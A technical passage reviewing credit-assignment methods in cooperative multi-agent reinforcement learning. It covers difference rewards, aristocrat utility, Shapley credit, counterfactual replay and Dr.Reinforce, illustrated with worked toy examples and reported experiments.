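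For the experiment, Wolpert and Tumer chose group values that would make this mistake do as much harm as possible, and started with random guesses about which agents each agent affected. G started low and fell further. At week 500, a separate program used past attendance to find, for each agent, the two others whose nights correlated most with that agent's, and added them to that agent's comparison. G then rose quickly to its maximum. With randomly generated group values, the same correction at week 2,000 caused a temporary dip before G reached the optimum. These results are averages over 50 runs.

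Correlation works here because followers copy their leader exactly. It is less reliable when two agents behave alike for another reason, such as both reacting to the weather.

### Measuring rewards before training

The rover measurements by Agogino and Tumer compare private rewards using only the task and the candidate rewards, without training agents. Training agents on each reward to see which team does best takes a long time. It can also be misleading when states are continuous and actions noisy, because a poor result may be due to the learning algorithm instead of the reward. The measurements cover both learnability and alignment, so the designer can see where a reward improves one but worsens the other.

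The measures take a hundredth of the time that full simulations do, which is strong evidence that they are useful for narrowing down a list of candidate rewards. The speed is weaker evidence that they can predict final performance in a new task, and Agogino and Tumer regard final performance as the best indicator of a good reward.

Alignment and learnability probably will not always predict which reward works better. Wolpert and Tumer warn that learnability leaves out anything specific to the learning algorithm, as well as general difficulties such as the number of situations an agent has to learn about. And if one reward is better aligned and another is more learnable, the designer has to guess which matters more. The answer may depend on how many agents there are and how long they can train.

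A rover that can't observe the distant members of its team may be unable to work out what G would have been without it. Agogino and Tumer also used their method to develop new rewards that suit such limits on observation and combine the best properties of the traditional ones.

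## Difference rewards and the choice of comparison

If c_i is agent i's default action, its difference reward is

$$D_i(a_i,a_{-i}) = G(a_i,a_{-i}) - G(c_i,a_{-i})$$

The default can be anything from staying at home to a blend of all the agent's options. Every default gives an aligned reward, but the choice affects how much noise remains in the reward and what the agent must know to compute it.

Suppose 99 agents on the beach with c = 7 have spread over the five sections in groups of 3, 6, 10, 20 and 60, and the last agent may join any section. G is 8.06 without that agent and 8.36 if it joins the group of three, so its difference reward for joining that group is 0.30 when the default is absence.

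### Four defaults on one beach

Using absence as the comparison means removing the agent entirely. As in the bar problem, the agent then needs only the head count at the place it picked. Wolpert and Tumer point out that economists do something closely related when they make each party bear its effects on others. But absence doesn't always make sense as a comparison. A junction with no traffic light is a different problem from one with a badly timed light, so a traffic system's designer might prefer to compare against a fixed action, such as an ordinary 30-second cycle.

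On the beach, the fixed default action could be to join the group of three. The reward then depends on attendance at two sections, the chosen one and the default one. An agent that takes the default action always receives 0.

The average action spreads the agent over all its options, which here means putting a fifth of a tourist on each section. The formula for v works with fractional attendance, but a simulator of physical robots might not be able to represent a fraction of a robot.

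The aristocrat utility averages the outcomes instead of the actions:

$$AU_i(a_i,a_{-i}) = G(a_i,a_{-i}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b)\,G(b,a_{-i})$$

Here π_i(b) is the probability that the agent picks action b. If it picks every section with probability 1/5, the average of G over its five options is 8.081. With a fifth of a tourist on each section instead, G is 8.097. The two values differ because v is curved.

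| Others on the section joined | Absence | Fixed action (join the three) | Average action | Aristocrat utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.305 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.281 |
| 6 | 0.029 | −0.276 | −0.011 | 0.005 |
| 10 | −0.111 | −0.416 | −0.151 | −0.135 |
| 20 | −0.103 | −0.408 | −0.143 | −0.127 |
| 60 | −0.001 | −0.306 | −0.041 | −0.025 |

The gap between any two rows is the same in every column, so the columns differ only in how much the reward changes when the other agents move.

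If the other agents had spread evenly instead, about 20 to a section, the last agent would lower G by about 0.10 wherever it went. With absence as the default, it would receive about −0.10 for any choice and might conclude that the section it picked was bad. The aristocrat utility would be close to zero, which is more informative because no section is much better than any other. This utility subtracts the expected G given everyone else's actions. Wolpert and Tumer showed that, under mild approximations, subtracting this value leaves less noise than subtracting any other term that the agent's action doesn't affect.

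### A reward that depends on the policy it trains

The aristocrat utility is awkward to learn from because computing it requires the agent's own action probabilities. As the agent learns, those probabilities change, and so does the reward.

On the beach, an agent that picks sections at random receives 0.281 for joining the section of three. Once it picks that section 90% of the time and spreads its other picks evenly, it receives 0.035 for the same action in the same situation, because its average is now close to the value of its best choice. At 99%, it receives 0.0035. A learner that still holds an estimate of 0.005 for the section of six, from when it picked at random, would now rate that section above the section of three, even though joining the six adds far less to G.

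The problem is worse for a learner that compares whole policies by their average reward. While the others' actions stay fixed, the aristocrat utility averages exactly zero under every policy, since it subtracts the policy's own average. A good policy and a terrible one would get the same score. (COMA avoids this by using such an average as a baseline in the gradient estimate, not as a reward.)

Wolpert and Tumer say there are ways around the problem, but they usually find it easier to choose a default that ignores the agent's current probabilities. They approximate the aristocrat utility by using the average action as the default. This approximation is exact only if the expected value of G equals G at the expected action, and they expect it to work well when G is fairly smooth.

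### The bar experiment of 2001

Wolpert and Tumer tested these choices in 2001 on six versions of the bar problem, with 60 agents and 20 runs each. The versions differ in how many of the seven nights an agent attends, from one to six, and in each version the agent has seven possible actions. They raised the ideal attendance c from 3 to 15 as the number of nights increased, to keep crowding roughly the same.

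The agents learned much as they did in the 1999 experiments, but the temperature, which sets how random their choices are, stayed constant during a run. Wolpert and Tumer tuned it separately for the team reward and the difference rewards, so settings that suited the difference rewards didn't put the team reward at a disadvantage.

They compared the team reward with three defaults: absence, attending all seven nights, and the average action. For the average, they assumed that every agent picked its seven actions equally often instead of tracking each agent's real average. They expected this assumption to be more accurate early in learning than later, when agents have specialised. In the best arrangement of the one-night version, six nights have three visitors each and the seventh has 42, so by the end most agents should be going on the same night nearly every week. The assumed average would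 then be inaccurate, but the error only adds noise.

| Reward | Attendance the agent needs to know | Choosing one night | Choosing six nights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average action | all seven nights | quickly reached the optimum | good |
| Absence | the nights it attended | quite good | slightly worse |
| All nights | six nights | poor | as good as the average action |
| Team reward | all seven nights | poor | worse still |

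Attending every night is such a bad default in the one-night version because it adds an imaginary visitor to each night the agent skipped, so the agent's reward includes noise from all of those nights. For example, near the best arrangement, one agent attends a quiet night and another moves from a second quiet night to a third. The first agent's reward doesn't change if the default is absence, but it falls by 0.011 if the default is the average action and by 0.065 if the default is attending every night.

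As agents choose more nights, their average action gets closer to attending every night. It is 1/7 of a visitor per night when they choose one night and 6/7 when they choose six, so it makes sense that the all-nights default caught up. But closeness to the average can't be the whole explanation, because the absence default's performance dropped only slightly in the six-night version, where it is as far from the average as the all-nights default is in the one-night version.

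The average action was also the least sensitive to temperature, and did well until the temperature was so high that agents chose almost at random. Absence worked over a narrower range of temperatures and scored lower, which Wolpert and Tumer take as evidence that the economists' remedy, which ignores noise, is not the best available. That seems right for the bar, where G is smooth and everyone can learn the attendance on all seven nights. But an agent that knows only the attendance on its own nights can still compute its reward with absence as the default, and loses little performance by doing so.

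### Credit averaged over every order of arrival

Every difference reward compares the full team with a team in which one agent does something else. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, also uses smaller teams. It imagines the agents joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

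The sum runs over every group C that doesn't include agent i, and n is the number of agents. The value v(C) is the team's gain when the agents in C act and the rest take default actions. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of C come before agent i. A difference reward uses only the term where C contains everyone else, which has a weight of 1/n in this sum.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three agents. Working alone, they produce 4, 4 and 1. Agents 1 and 2 together produce 11, either of them with agent 3 produces 8, and all three produce 14. The agents can join in six orders, and agent 1 is first in two of them, second in two and last in two. It adds 4 when it joins first, 7 when second and 6 when last, so its average contribution is 5.67.

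| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 5.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 14 |
| Difference reward | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |

The Shapley credits add up to what the team produced, but the difference rewards add up to 1 more, because they count some of the benefit of working together more than once. When agents duplicate each other's work, the difference rewards add up to less than the team produced. If two robots stand at a site worth 1 that needs only one of them, each has a difference reward of 0, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5.

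The Shapley value is the only rule that splits the total exactly, treats interchangeable agents alike, gives nothing to an agent that never changes the result, and, when two tasks are combined, gives each agent the sum of its credits for the separate tasks. These properties are attractive for dividing a payment, but none of the four ensures that credit is aligned, which matters more for training agents.

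For example, suppose agent 2 produces 0 alone and agent 1 has two actions, x and y. Action x yields 0 if agent 1 works alone and 10 if both work, so agent 1's credit for x is the average of the two, 5. Action y yields 12 alone and 4 with agent 2, so agent 1's credit for y is 8. Agent 1 therefore learns to choose y, and the team gets 4 instead of 10. The difference reward, with agent 1's absence as the default, is 10 for x and 4 for y.

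Shapley credit fails here because half of it depends on what agent 1 would have produced alone. That amount changes with agent 1's action, even though agent 1 never works alone.

A common assumption in Shapley-based methods is convexity, meaning that an agent never adds less by joining a larger group. Garrido-Merchán notes that the Shapley credits then lie in the core, so no group of agents could produce more on its own than the sum of its credits. Convexity rules out action y, which adds 12 alone and only 4 with others, but it does not guarantee alignment. If y instead yields 9 both alone and with agent 2, both actions satisfy convexity, but y earns more credit than x (9 versus 5) even though the team produces less with y (9 versus 10). A much stronger assumption is that the team's output is the sum of the agents' separate contributions. The Shapley value then equals the difference reward,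 so it is aligned, but there is no reason to compute it.

The methods also have to assume that v is meaningful for every partial team, including many that never occur in training. With 20 agents, the exact formula requires 524,288 comparisons for each agent, so practical methods average over a sample of the orders.

### Tasks that need several agents at once

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes tightly coupled tasks, which give a reward only when several agents act together, so a single agent acting alone can't make any difference.

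Suppose a site is worth 9 if at least three rovers observe it at the same moment. When only one or two rovers are there, each has a difference reward of 0, because G is 0 with or without it. When a third arrives, all three receive 9. If each of the three wanders onto the site a tenth of the time, independently of the others, this happens in one step out of a thousand. A fourth rover brings everyone's difference reward back to 0, because any three are enough, whereas the Shapley value would give each of the four 2.25.

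G doesn't change when the first rover arrives at the site, so any reward that encourages the rover to go there can't be fully aligned with G.

*D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) does this by adding imagined copies of the agent as partners, rather than removing the agent, and measuring how much the team's score rises. A lone rover at the site needs two copies to raise G from 0 to 9, a gain of 4.5 per copy. When a second real rover arrives, one copy is enough, and the gain per copy is 9. A reward based on the gain per copy therefore increases as real partners gather.

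This also shows how such a reward can mislead. If the lone rover could survey a site worth 1 by itself, the team would be better off if it surveyed that site until help was on its way. But the rover would be rewarded 4.5 for the imagined team and only 1 for the real observation, so it would stay where it is, possibly for the whole episode. Copies also help only if the partners are interchangeable. If a site needs one rover with a camera and another with a drill, two more rovers with cameras add nothing.

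### Replaying the moment without the agent

The most direct way to compute a difference reward is to rerun the same moment without the agent's action. Tumer and Agogino did this in 2007 by running an air traffic simulator one extra time for each agent. Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator can restore any moment of a fire, including the state of the simulator's random number generator.

Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. At each step, every agent chooses one of 20 combinations of a move and a way of suppressing the fire. The difference reward is the burning that an agent's suppression prevents in that step. Moghaddasi also tried replacing the whole action, either with the same move and no suppression or with standing still, and got exactly the same credit in all 256 sampled cases. That is because a move alone can't affect the fire within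 one step. (It also means that the reward leaves out any later spread that a firebreak stops.)

The actual and counterfactual simulations of a moment must use the same random draws, because the difference between two independent fires mostly reflects chance. When Moghaddasi let the fire spread independently in each, the variance of the reward rose 934-fold, and almost half of the credits became negative even though suppression can never increase burning in this simulator.

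For the main comparison, Moghaddasi kept the learning algorithm the same and changed only the reward, training eight teams on each. The burn score measures how long the cells burned, averaged over the map, so lower is better. On 30 new fires, teams scored 26.6% with the shared reward, 24.7% with a local reward for suppression next to the fire, and 20.9% with the difference reward. Teams with the difference reward scored lower in all eight matched comparisons against each of the others. After two rule changes that made crews carry water and let firebreaks start from burned ground, they again scored lowest, at 11.3%, compared with 21.2% for the shared reward and 17.5% for the local one.

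The local reward did worse because it gives full credit to each of two crews that treat the same cell and counts suppression near the fire even when it saves nothing. The result is good evidence for difference rewards when the designer has an exact simulator, which most designers don't have.

### Estimating the comparison

Without a simulator, the designer has to estimate what G would have been. If the agent receives the true G and only the subtracted term is estimated, even a badly wrong estimate won't harm alignment, as long as it doesn't vary with the agent's own action.

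For example, a rover's action A might give a G of 10 and action B a G of 8, where the correct term to subtract is 5. If the estimate of that term is 50 for both actions, the rover receives −40 for A and −42 for B and still prefers A. But if the estimate is 7 after A and 4 after B, the rover receives 3 for A and 4 for B, and learns to prefer B, the worse action. In general, the rover is misled whenever switching to a better action raises the estimate by more than it raises G.

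#### Learning a model of G

Moghaddasi briefly describes a different approach by Colby and colleagues (2015), in which each agent learned its own estimate of the team's score and used it in place of the formula for G. Colby and colleagues judged the estimates by the team's final performance. When both terms of the difference reward come from a learned model, the reward is aligned with that model, which may differ from the real G.

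*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a game where this can go wrong. Two agents act in turn, and the second sees the first one's action. The team gets +1 if both actions are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise. A model that adds up one term for each agent can't represent this reward, because whether an even number is good depends on the other agent's action. If all combinations are equally common in the data, the best such model predicts 0 for everything, and the second agent gets no credit for a choice that changes the team's reward by 2.

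Adding terms for pairs of actions raised the share of reward variation that the model explained on new data from 18% to 64%, and reduced the error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. Terms for larger groups of actions would extend this to more complicated tasks, but the number of terms grows quickly with the size of the team.

#### A good forecast can give bad credit

A neural network can remove the need to list the terms. Moghaddasi trained critics to predict the team's return for each of an agent's 20 actions, given the fire and the other agents' actions. The agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus the average prediction over all its actions, as in the aristocrat utility.

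Four of these critics explained 91% to 95% of the variation in returns. Moghaddasi then checked the credit they assigned to each action by replaying the action many times to the end of the fire. The credit was 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large in another check that used earlier moments and more replays. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before training. In some situations all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, but the critics still gave some actions more credit than others.

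These findings are compatible because credit is a small difference between large numbers. A critic that is usually off by 1 forecasts well if returns vary by 10 from fire to fire, but the same error can hide an agent's credit if the agent's choice changes the return by only 0.05. Teams that learned from the critics' credit had a burn score of 27.0%, no better than with the shared reward. Half of these teams had got stuck on policies that could no longer change, but the score was still 27.3% after Moghaddasi removed the network limit that caused this. These results cover only one type of critic on one task, but they are a good reason to test credit directly.

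#### Subtracting what belongs to the others

Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, split the team's value into parts and tried to subtract only the parts that belong to other agents. They used successor features, which are forecasts of how much of each feature of the environment an agent will meet, with later encounters discounted. They estimated the team's value by multiplying each forecast by a learned weight and adding the results.

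The method also learns a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, which measures how much that feature reflects the agent's own contribution. Suppose the team's value is 10, of which 6 comes from an agent's feature for a nearby enemy and 4 from its feature for a distant one. If the learned numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, the method subtracts 0.6 for the nearby enemy and 3.6 for the distant one, leaving the agent a value of 5.8. Kim and colleagues trained these numbers to make the agent's value more learnable.

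In StarCraft II combat scenarios, the method matched the other methods on easy maps and was the only one to solve the two maps with the largest teams. It learned more slowly than some of the others on a simple chase with three predators, where there was less noise to remove. In a capture-the-flag game, Kim and colleagues measured both properties during training and found that learnability rose while alignment fell slightly.

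They attribute this to their approximation, which is plausible. The method calculates the subtracted part from the agent's own observations, and the agent's actions affect what it observes next. An agent could therefore raise its private value by moving to where it forecasts a smaller contribution from the others, even if this doesn't help the team. The measured loss was small, but nothing in the method ensures that it would be small on another task.

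#### Learned defaults for continuous control

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an agent can't average over all of them one by one. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2027) instead draws one default action at random from the agent's stored experience at each training step, and subtracts the critic's value for that action from its value for the action taken. The default improves as the agent does. In one driving task, the defaults for two of the cars were close to straight ahead at first but steered left around an obstacle by the end.

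The current action does not affect the draw, so the default adds no bias. A default that depended on the current action, such as "steer slightly less than now", would break this condition, just as the rover's faulty estimate does.

The trained cars collided in 3% of episodes with two cars and one obstacle, and in 9% with seven cars and two obstacles. COMA's rates were 86% and 42%. We can learn little about credit assignment from this comparison, because Huang's cars could steer freely while COMA and most of the other methods had to choose among five coarse manoeuvres. A comparison with three cars is more informative because steering was continuous in every case. There, the sampled default also beat a fixed default of driving straight ahead and the average of 32 past actions.

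The average action may have done poorly here, despite doing well in the bar experiment, because steering is a bad case for averaging. If a car sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, its average action is to drive straight into the obstacle. In the bar problem, G is smooth enough that a seventh of a visitor on each night is a reasonable substitute for a real visitor.

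Other results are harder to explain. Huang found that one sampled default worked better than averaging the critic's values over 30 or more samples, and attributes this to extra bias from averaging. But the averaged values don't depend on the agent's action, so their average doesn't either, and averaging should reduce noise without adding bias. When a policy always chooses the same angle in a given situation, its gradient depends on how the critic's value changes with that angle, and subtracting a constant doesn't affect that. The improvement may come from something else, such as the network weights that the cars share. With only three runs per experiment, some of it could also be chance.

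## Difference rewards over many time steps

In a one-shot game, difference rewards leave the equilibria unchanged because an agent's action can't affect the term the designer subtracts. When a team acts over many steps, designers usually give each agent a difference reward at each step, which compares its action with its default action in the current state. But the agent's earlier actions helped produce that state, so they can change the terms subtracted later. An agent may therefore get more reward by making those terms smaller than by raising G.

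Suppose agent 1 can repair a machine at step 1 or leave it broken, and the team earns nothing until step 2. If the machine works at step 2, the team earns 10 whether or not agent 1 helps. If it is broken, the team earns 4 if agent 1 helps and 0 otherwise. Agent 1's default action is to do nothing.

At step 1, agent 1's difference reward is 0 whatever it does. At step 2, it is 10 − 10 = 0 if agent 1 repaired the machine, and 4 − 0 = 4 if it didn't. An agent that maximises its total difference reward therefore leaves the machine broken, which makes the team depend on it at step 2 and lowers the team's reward from 10 to 4.

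The reward is aligned at each step taken separately. With a broken machine, for example, helping is the right choice at step 2, and the reward encourages it. The failure appears only in the total. Let R(s, a) be the team's reward for joint action a in state s, so that G is the discounted sum of R over the episode. The agent's total is then

$$\sum_t \gamma^t D_{i,t} = G - \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, c_i, a_{-i,t})$$

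The states s_t depend on agent i's earlier actions, and so do the others' actions a_−i,t if the others react to the state. The total is guaranteed to be aligned only if agent i does not influence the subtracted sum on the right. In the example, repairing the machine raises G by 6 but raises the subtracted sum by 10.

### Comparing whole episodes

One remedy is to replay the whole episode with the agent taking its default action at every step. In the replay, agent 1 neither repairs the machine nor helps, so the team earns 0. Agent 1's reward for the episode is then 10 if it repairs the machine and 4 if it doesn't, the same gap as in G. The agent's real choices don't affect the replay, so the one-shot proof applies again, with whole policies in place of single actions.

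This requires a simulator that can reproduce how the other agents would have reacted, and a separate replay for each agent. A team of 100 needs 100 extra episodes for every real one. The replay may also drift far from the real episode, and then subtracting its return removes less noise. Each agent gets a single number for the episode, so it still has to learn which of its actions mattered.

To credit individual actions, a designer could start a new replay at every step, in which the agent follows its default from then on. Each result fairly measures the action at that step, but the agent shouldn't maximise their sum. In the repair example, the results add up to 10 + 0 = 10 with the repair and 4 + 4 = 8 without it, so the advantage of repairing shrinks from 6 to 2, and with other numbers it could disappear.

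#### Recounting the tokens

Some tasks allow a replay that takes less computation. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, trained agents to collect tokens on a grid, where each token is available once per episode. To compute an agent's difference reward, they deleted its path from the record of the episode and recounted the tokens the others would have collected on their actual paths. The recount gives a reward for each step, and these rewards add up to the difference for the whole episode.

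In their two-step example, agent 2 can reach a token worth 10 in one step or a token worth 5 in two. Agent 1 walks towards the token worth 10 and arrives at step 2. The table compares the recount with an ordinary per-step difference reward, which takes the tokens left on the grid as given.

| Agent 2 takes | Recount, steps 1 and 2 | Recount, total | Per-step comparison, total | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
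| the token worth 10 | 10, then −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| the token worth 5 | 0, then 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The −10 arises because agent 1 reaches a square that agent 2 has already emptied. Without agent 2, agent 1 would have collected 10 there. The per-step comparison omits this loss because the token is gone by step 2 whether or not agent 2 acts in that step. A reward based on that comparison would lead agent 2 to take the token worth 10, just as a selfish reward would.

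With 10 agents on a 10-by-10 grid and 10 steps per episode, agents trained on the recount performed almost optimally. Agents trained on the team reward learned slowly, and selfish agents did worse than agents that moved at random. Training on the team reward worked even less well with 100 agents on a larger grid.

The recount suits this task because each agent observed only its own position, so removing one agent would hardly have changed the others' routes within an episode. If the agents could see each other, the recount would not account for any detours the others made because of the removed agent.

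The aristocrat utility was harder to extend to many time steps. With four moves per step, ten steps give about a million possible sequences, so Tumer and colleagues averaged over only the four moves available at the latest step. That comparison takes the agent's earlier moves as given, so the whole-episode guarantee doesn't cover it. With 10 agents, this version worked well but no better than the recount.

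### Clamping everything the agent can affect

Wolpert and Tumer found a way to avoid the replay. They define an agent's effect set as every part of the history, at any time and for any agent, that would change if the agent's initial state changed. The environment counts as an agent. The designer "clamps" the effect set by replacing everything in it with fixed values, then subtracts the value of G for this altered history from its value for the actual one. Whatever is left of the actual history is outside the agent's influence, so the subtracted term can't depend on the agent's choices.

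In the repair example, the effect set contains agent 1's actions and the condition of the machine. If the designer clamps agent 1 to doing nothing, the subtracted term is always 0 when the machine is clamped to broken and always 10 when the machine is clamped to working.

| Reward for agent 1 | After repairing | After not repairing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team reward | 10 | 4 |
| Clamp agent 1's actions only | 0 | 4 |
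| Replay the episode without agent 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Clamp the effect set, machine broken | 10 | 4 |
| Clamp the effect set, machine working | 0 | −6 |

The designer needs to know G, the actual history and the effect set, but not what would have happened otherwise. Wolpert and colleagues point out that clamping is a purely mathematical operation, so the altered history doesn't have to be possible. In the altered history, the machine can be working even though nobody repaired it, as long as G can still be computed.

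It is hard to know what belongs in agent 1's effect set, and influence tends to spread. If the other agents plan their work around the machine, their later actions belong in the set too. In a closely connected team, the set could soon include almost everything. The subtracted term would then be nearly constant, and the agent would in effect receive the team reward with all its noise.

Clamping only the agent's own actions, as Wolpert and Tumer did in their 2001 bar experiment, removes more noise and requires no knowledge of who affects whom. But it gives up the guarantee of alignment, unless the agent has no effect on anything else that matters to the subtracted term. In the repair example, the machine stays in whatever condition agent 1 left it, which brings back the rewards of 0 and 4.

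The approximation fails for the same reason in the leader-follower version of the bar problem. In the ordinary version, agents affect each other only through what they learn from week to week. Wolpert and colleagues take the agents' convergence to the best arrangement as a sign that this influence does no harm.

### Systems with known dynamics

Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, study systems in which the agents act once, at the start of an episode, and the system then evolves according to a known rule. Computing a difference reward would normally mean running that evolution again for each agent. If the rule is linear, a subtraction is enough:

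$$z_{-i} = z - a_i\,c_i$$

Here z is the observed final state, a_i is agent i's initial action, and c_i is the effect of one unit of that action on each part of the final state. Suppose z = (8, 5), a_i = 1 and c_i = (3, 1). Without agent i's action, the final state would have been (5, 4). If G is the product of the state's two parts, the agent's difference reward is 40 − 20 = 20.

Under a quadratic rule, an action's effect also depends on the other agents' actions. Wolpert and Lawson treat each pair of actions as an extra variable, so the designer has to subtract one term per agent rather than a single term. For more complicated rules they use a Taylor approximation, which uses the slope of the rule at the actual starting point to estimate the effect of removing an action. The starting point includes the agent's own action, which can therefore still slightly influence the subtracted term,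 so alignment is only approximate.

The experiments tested these rewards with 50 agents, including cases where each agent could observe only 75% or 25% of the final state. Under linear dynamics, even the difference rewards based on 25% of the final state clearly outperformed the team reward based on all of it.

When only part of the state is visible, there are two ways to compute the difference. Subtracting a partially observed term from the full G keeps the reward aligned but leaves in the noise from the unobserved part. Using the partial view for both terms removes that noise, but the reward is no longer fully aligned. With 75% of the state visible, the second method reduced alignment to about 90%, yet the agents consistently did better with it than with the fully aligned reward.

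A little misalignment isn't always worthwhile. In a harder nonlinear task, where changes were more likely to lower G than to raise it, the misaligned reward based on 75% of the state was still one of the two best, but the one based on 25% of the state performed worst, below the team reward.

### Can difference rewards change the equilibria?

Devlin and colleagues end their 2014 paper by saying that there must be some task in which difference rewards change the Nash equilibria. Their remark is about tasks with many steps, so it doesn't contradict the proof that difference rewards never change the equilibria of one-shot games.

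They base the remark on a theorem that, for a single learner, any bonus that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some task. They write the difference reward as G plus a bonus equal to minus the value of the next state without agent i, which isn't potential-based. This doesn't matter in a one-shot game, because the agent can't affect the bonus. Over several steps it can, and in the repair example this changes the equilibrium. Agent 1 repairs the machine under the team reward, but can gain by leaving it broken under the per-step difference reward.

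The example is also more direct evidence than the theorem. The theorem allows any combination of bonus and team reward, but the bonus in a difference reward comes from G, so the theorem alone does not show that difference rewards must fail in some case.

Devlin and colleagues' own multi-step experiments don't show such a change. Each agent knows only which section it is on in the beach task, and only its own coordinates in the grid task, so its moves don't affect where the others go within an episode, except possibly through what the others learn. The points of interest also don't run out when an agent observes them. The subtracted terms depend only on the other agents' positions, so the per-step difference reward stays aligned over the whole episode. A task with machines to repair, or tokens that disappear, would be a harder test.

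### Dr.Reinforce

A more recent algorithm combines per-step difference rewards with neural-network policies. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, start from REINFORCE, a standard method that runs an episode and then adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. Actions followed by high returns become more likely relative to the others. In a team, every agent would normally use the same team return. Their algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, replaces it with a difference return:

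$$\Delta G_{i,t} = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\Big[R(s_k,a_k) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid s_k)\,R(s_k,b,a_{-i,k})\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the aristocrat utility for step k, computed under the agent's current policy.

#### What happens to delayed credit

In a one-shot game, the aristocrat utility averages to zero under any policy. If the agents choose independently given the state, the same is true of the bracket for any later step k, once the state and the others' actions at that step are fixed. This is because agent i draws its action from π_i, the same probabilities that weight the subtracted average. An action at step t can change which states the team reaches later, but the later brackets average to zero in every state, good or bad. On average, only the bracket for step t affects the update for that action, while the later brackets add noise and give it no credit.

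Suppose agent 1 helps with a broken machine half the time. The average reward at step 2 is then 2, so the agent's aristocrat utility is +2 when it helps and −2 when it doesn't, averaging zero. If it has repaired the machine, its utility at step 2 is always 0. On average, the agent therefore gets no signal to repair the machine or to leave it broken. The ordinary team return would be 10 if the agent repaired the machine and 2 on average if it didn't. With Dr.Reinforce, the agent doesn't learn to make itself indispensable, as it would with a fixed default, but it doesn't learn to repair the machine either.

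Agogino and Tumer found a similar problem when they treated each decision in one agent's sequence as a member of a team. A decision's difference reward equals the sum of all the rewards that follow it if the calculation covers the whole episode, but only the immediate reward remains if the unknown future is left out. They compare leaving out the future with discounting it completely, and warn that such a flaw is much harder to notice in a system with many agents.

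#### The convergence theorem

Castellini and colleagues state that Dr.Reinforce converges to a local optimum of the team's return, given a shared reward and standard conditions on the neural networks. This seems to conflict with the result for the repair example.

The proof treats everything that Dr.Reinforce subtracts as a baseline. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if, given the state and the other agents' actions, the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's current action. The subtracted average for the current step meets this condition, but the averages for later steps may not, because they depend on later states that the current action may influence. The proof nevertheless moves the whole baseline outside the sum over the agent's current action.

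The step is easier to see in a later version of the proof, in *Improved Representations for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, 2022), where the probabilities of later states are written out. The probability of the next state depends on the agent's current action, but the proof sums over that action as if the probability didn't depend on it.

The argument holds for one-shot tasks, and for longer tasks in which an agent's action doesn't affect the terms subtracted at later time steps. The theorem doesn't include this condition, but the repair example shows that something like it is necessary. In that example, the average update for repairing is zero, although repairing more often would raise the team's return.

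#### The learned reward network

Dr.Reinforce needs the team's reward for actions that the agent didn't take. When no formula for that reward is available, a version called Dr.ReinforceR trains a neural network to predict it from the state and the joint action. Dr.ReinforceR uses the observed reward for the action taken and the network's predictions for the average over the agent's possible actions.

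COMA instead learns to predict the team's whole future return. This is harder because the correct prediction changes whenever the policies change, and COMA's critic learns partly from its own predictions. The average immediate reward for a given state and joint action stays the same throughout training. Castellini and colleagues argue that this makes the reward network easier to train, even though it must cover just as many joint actions.

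A more accurate network can remove useful credit along with the noise. If the network predicted 0 for everything, Dr.ReinforceR would subtract nothing and would be the same as REINFORCE with the team return, which is noisy but includes delayed credit. With perfect predictions, delayed credit would average to zero, as in Dr.Reinforce.

#### Rovers and predators

Castellini tested both versions on 10-by-10 grids with teams of three, five and eight agents, and ran each experiment ten times. The other methods included COMA, REINFORCE with the team return, and an adaptation of Colby and colleagues' method, in which each agent learns its own reward estimate.

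In one task, rovers had to spread out to cover an equal number of landmarks. At every step, the reward depended on the distance from each landmark to the nearest rover, with a penalty for collisions. Both versions of Dr.Reinforce beat all the other methods, and the version with a learned reward network did about as well as the one given the true reward function. Their lead shrank as teams grew. Castellini attributes this to every rover having an incentive to head for the most neglected landmark, which leaves another uncovered.

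This task suits a method that credits only immediate effects, because a step towards an uncovered landmark usually improves the reward at once. In the other task, which is less obviously suitable, predators chased a randomly moving prey, and the team earned a bonus only when a predator was within one cell of the prey. A predator several cells away gets no immediate benefit from moving closer, yet Dr.Reinforce and Dr.ReinforceR again did best. The policies take relative positions as input, so a predator that learns to approach a nearby prey may do the same from further away. REINFORCE with the team return and Colby and colleagues' method did almost as well, even with larger teams, while COMA did very poorly.

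These results are good evidence that the learned reward network is practical on small grids. But neither task requires an agent to give up reward now for a larger reward later, so the results don't show whether the method can learn to do so.

#### Keeping some of the later credit

A simple way to keep delayed credit would be to subtract the agent's average reward only at the current step and leave later rewards unchanged. That baseline doesn't depend on the agent's current action, so the average gradient would be correct, but the later rewards would bring back much of the noise from the other agents.

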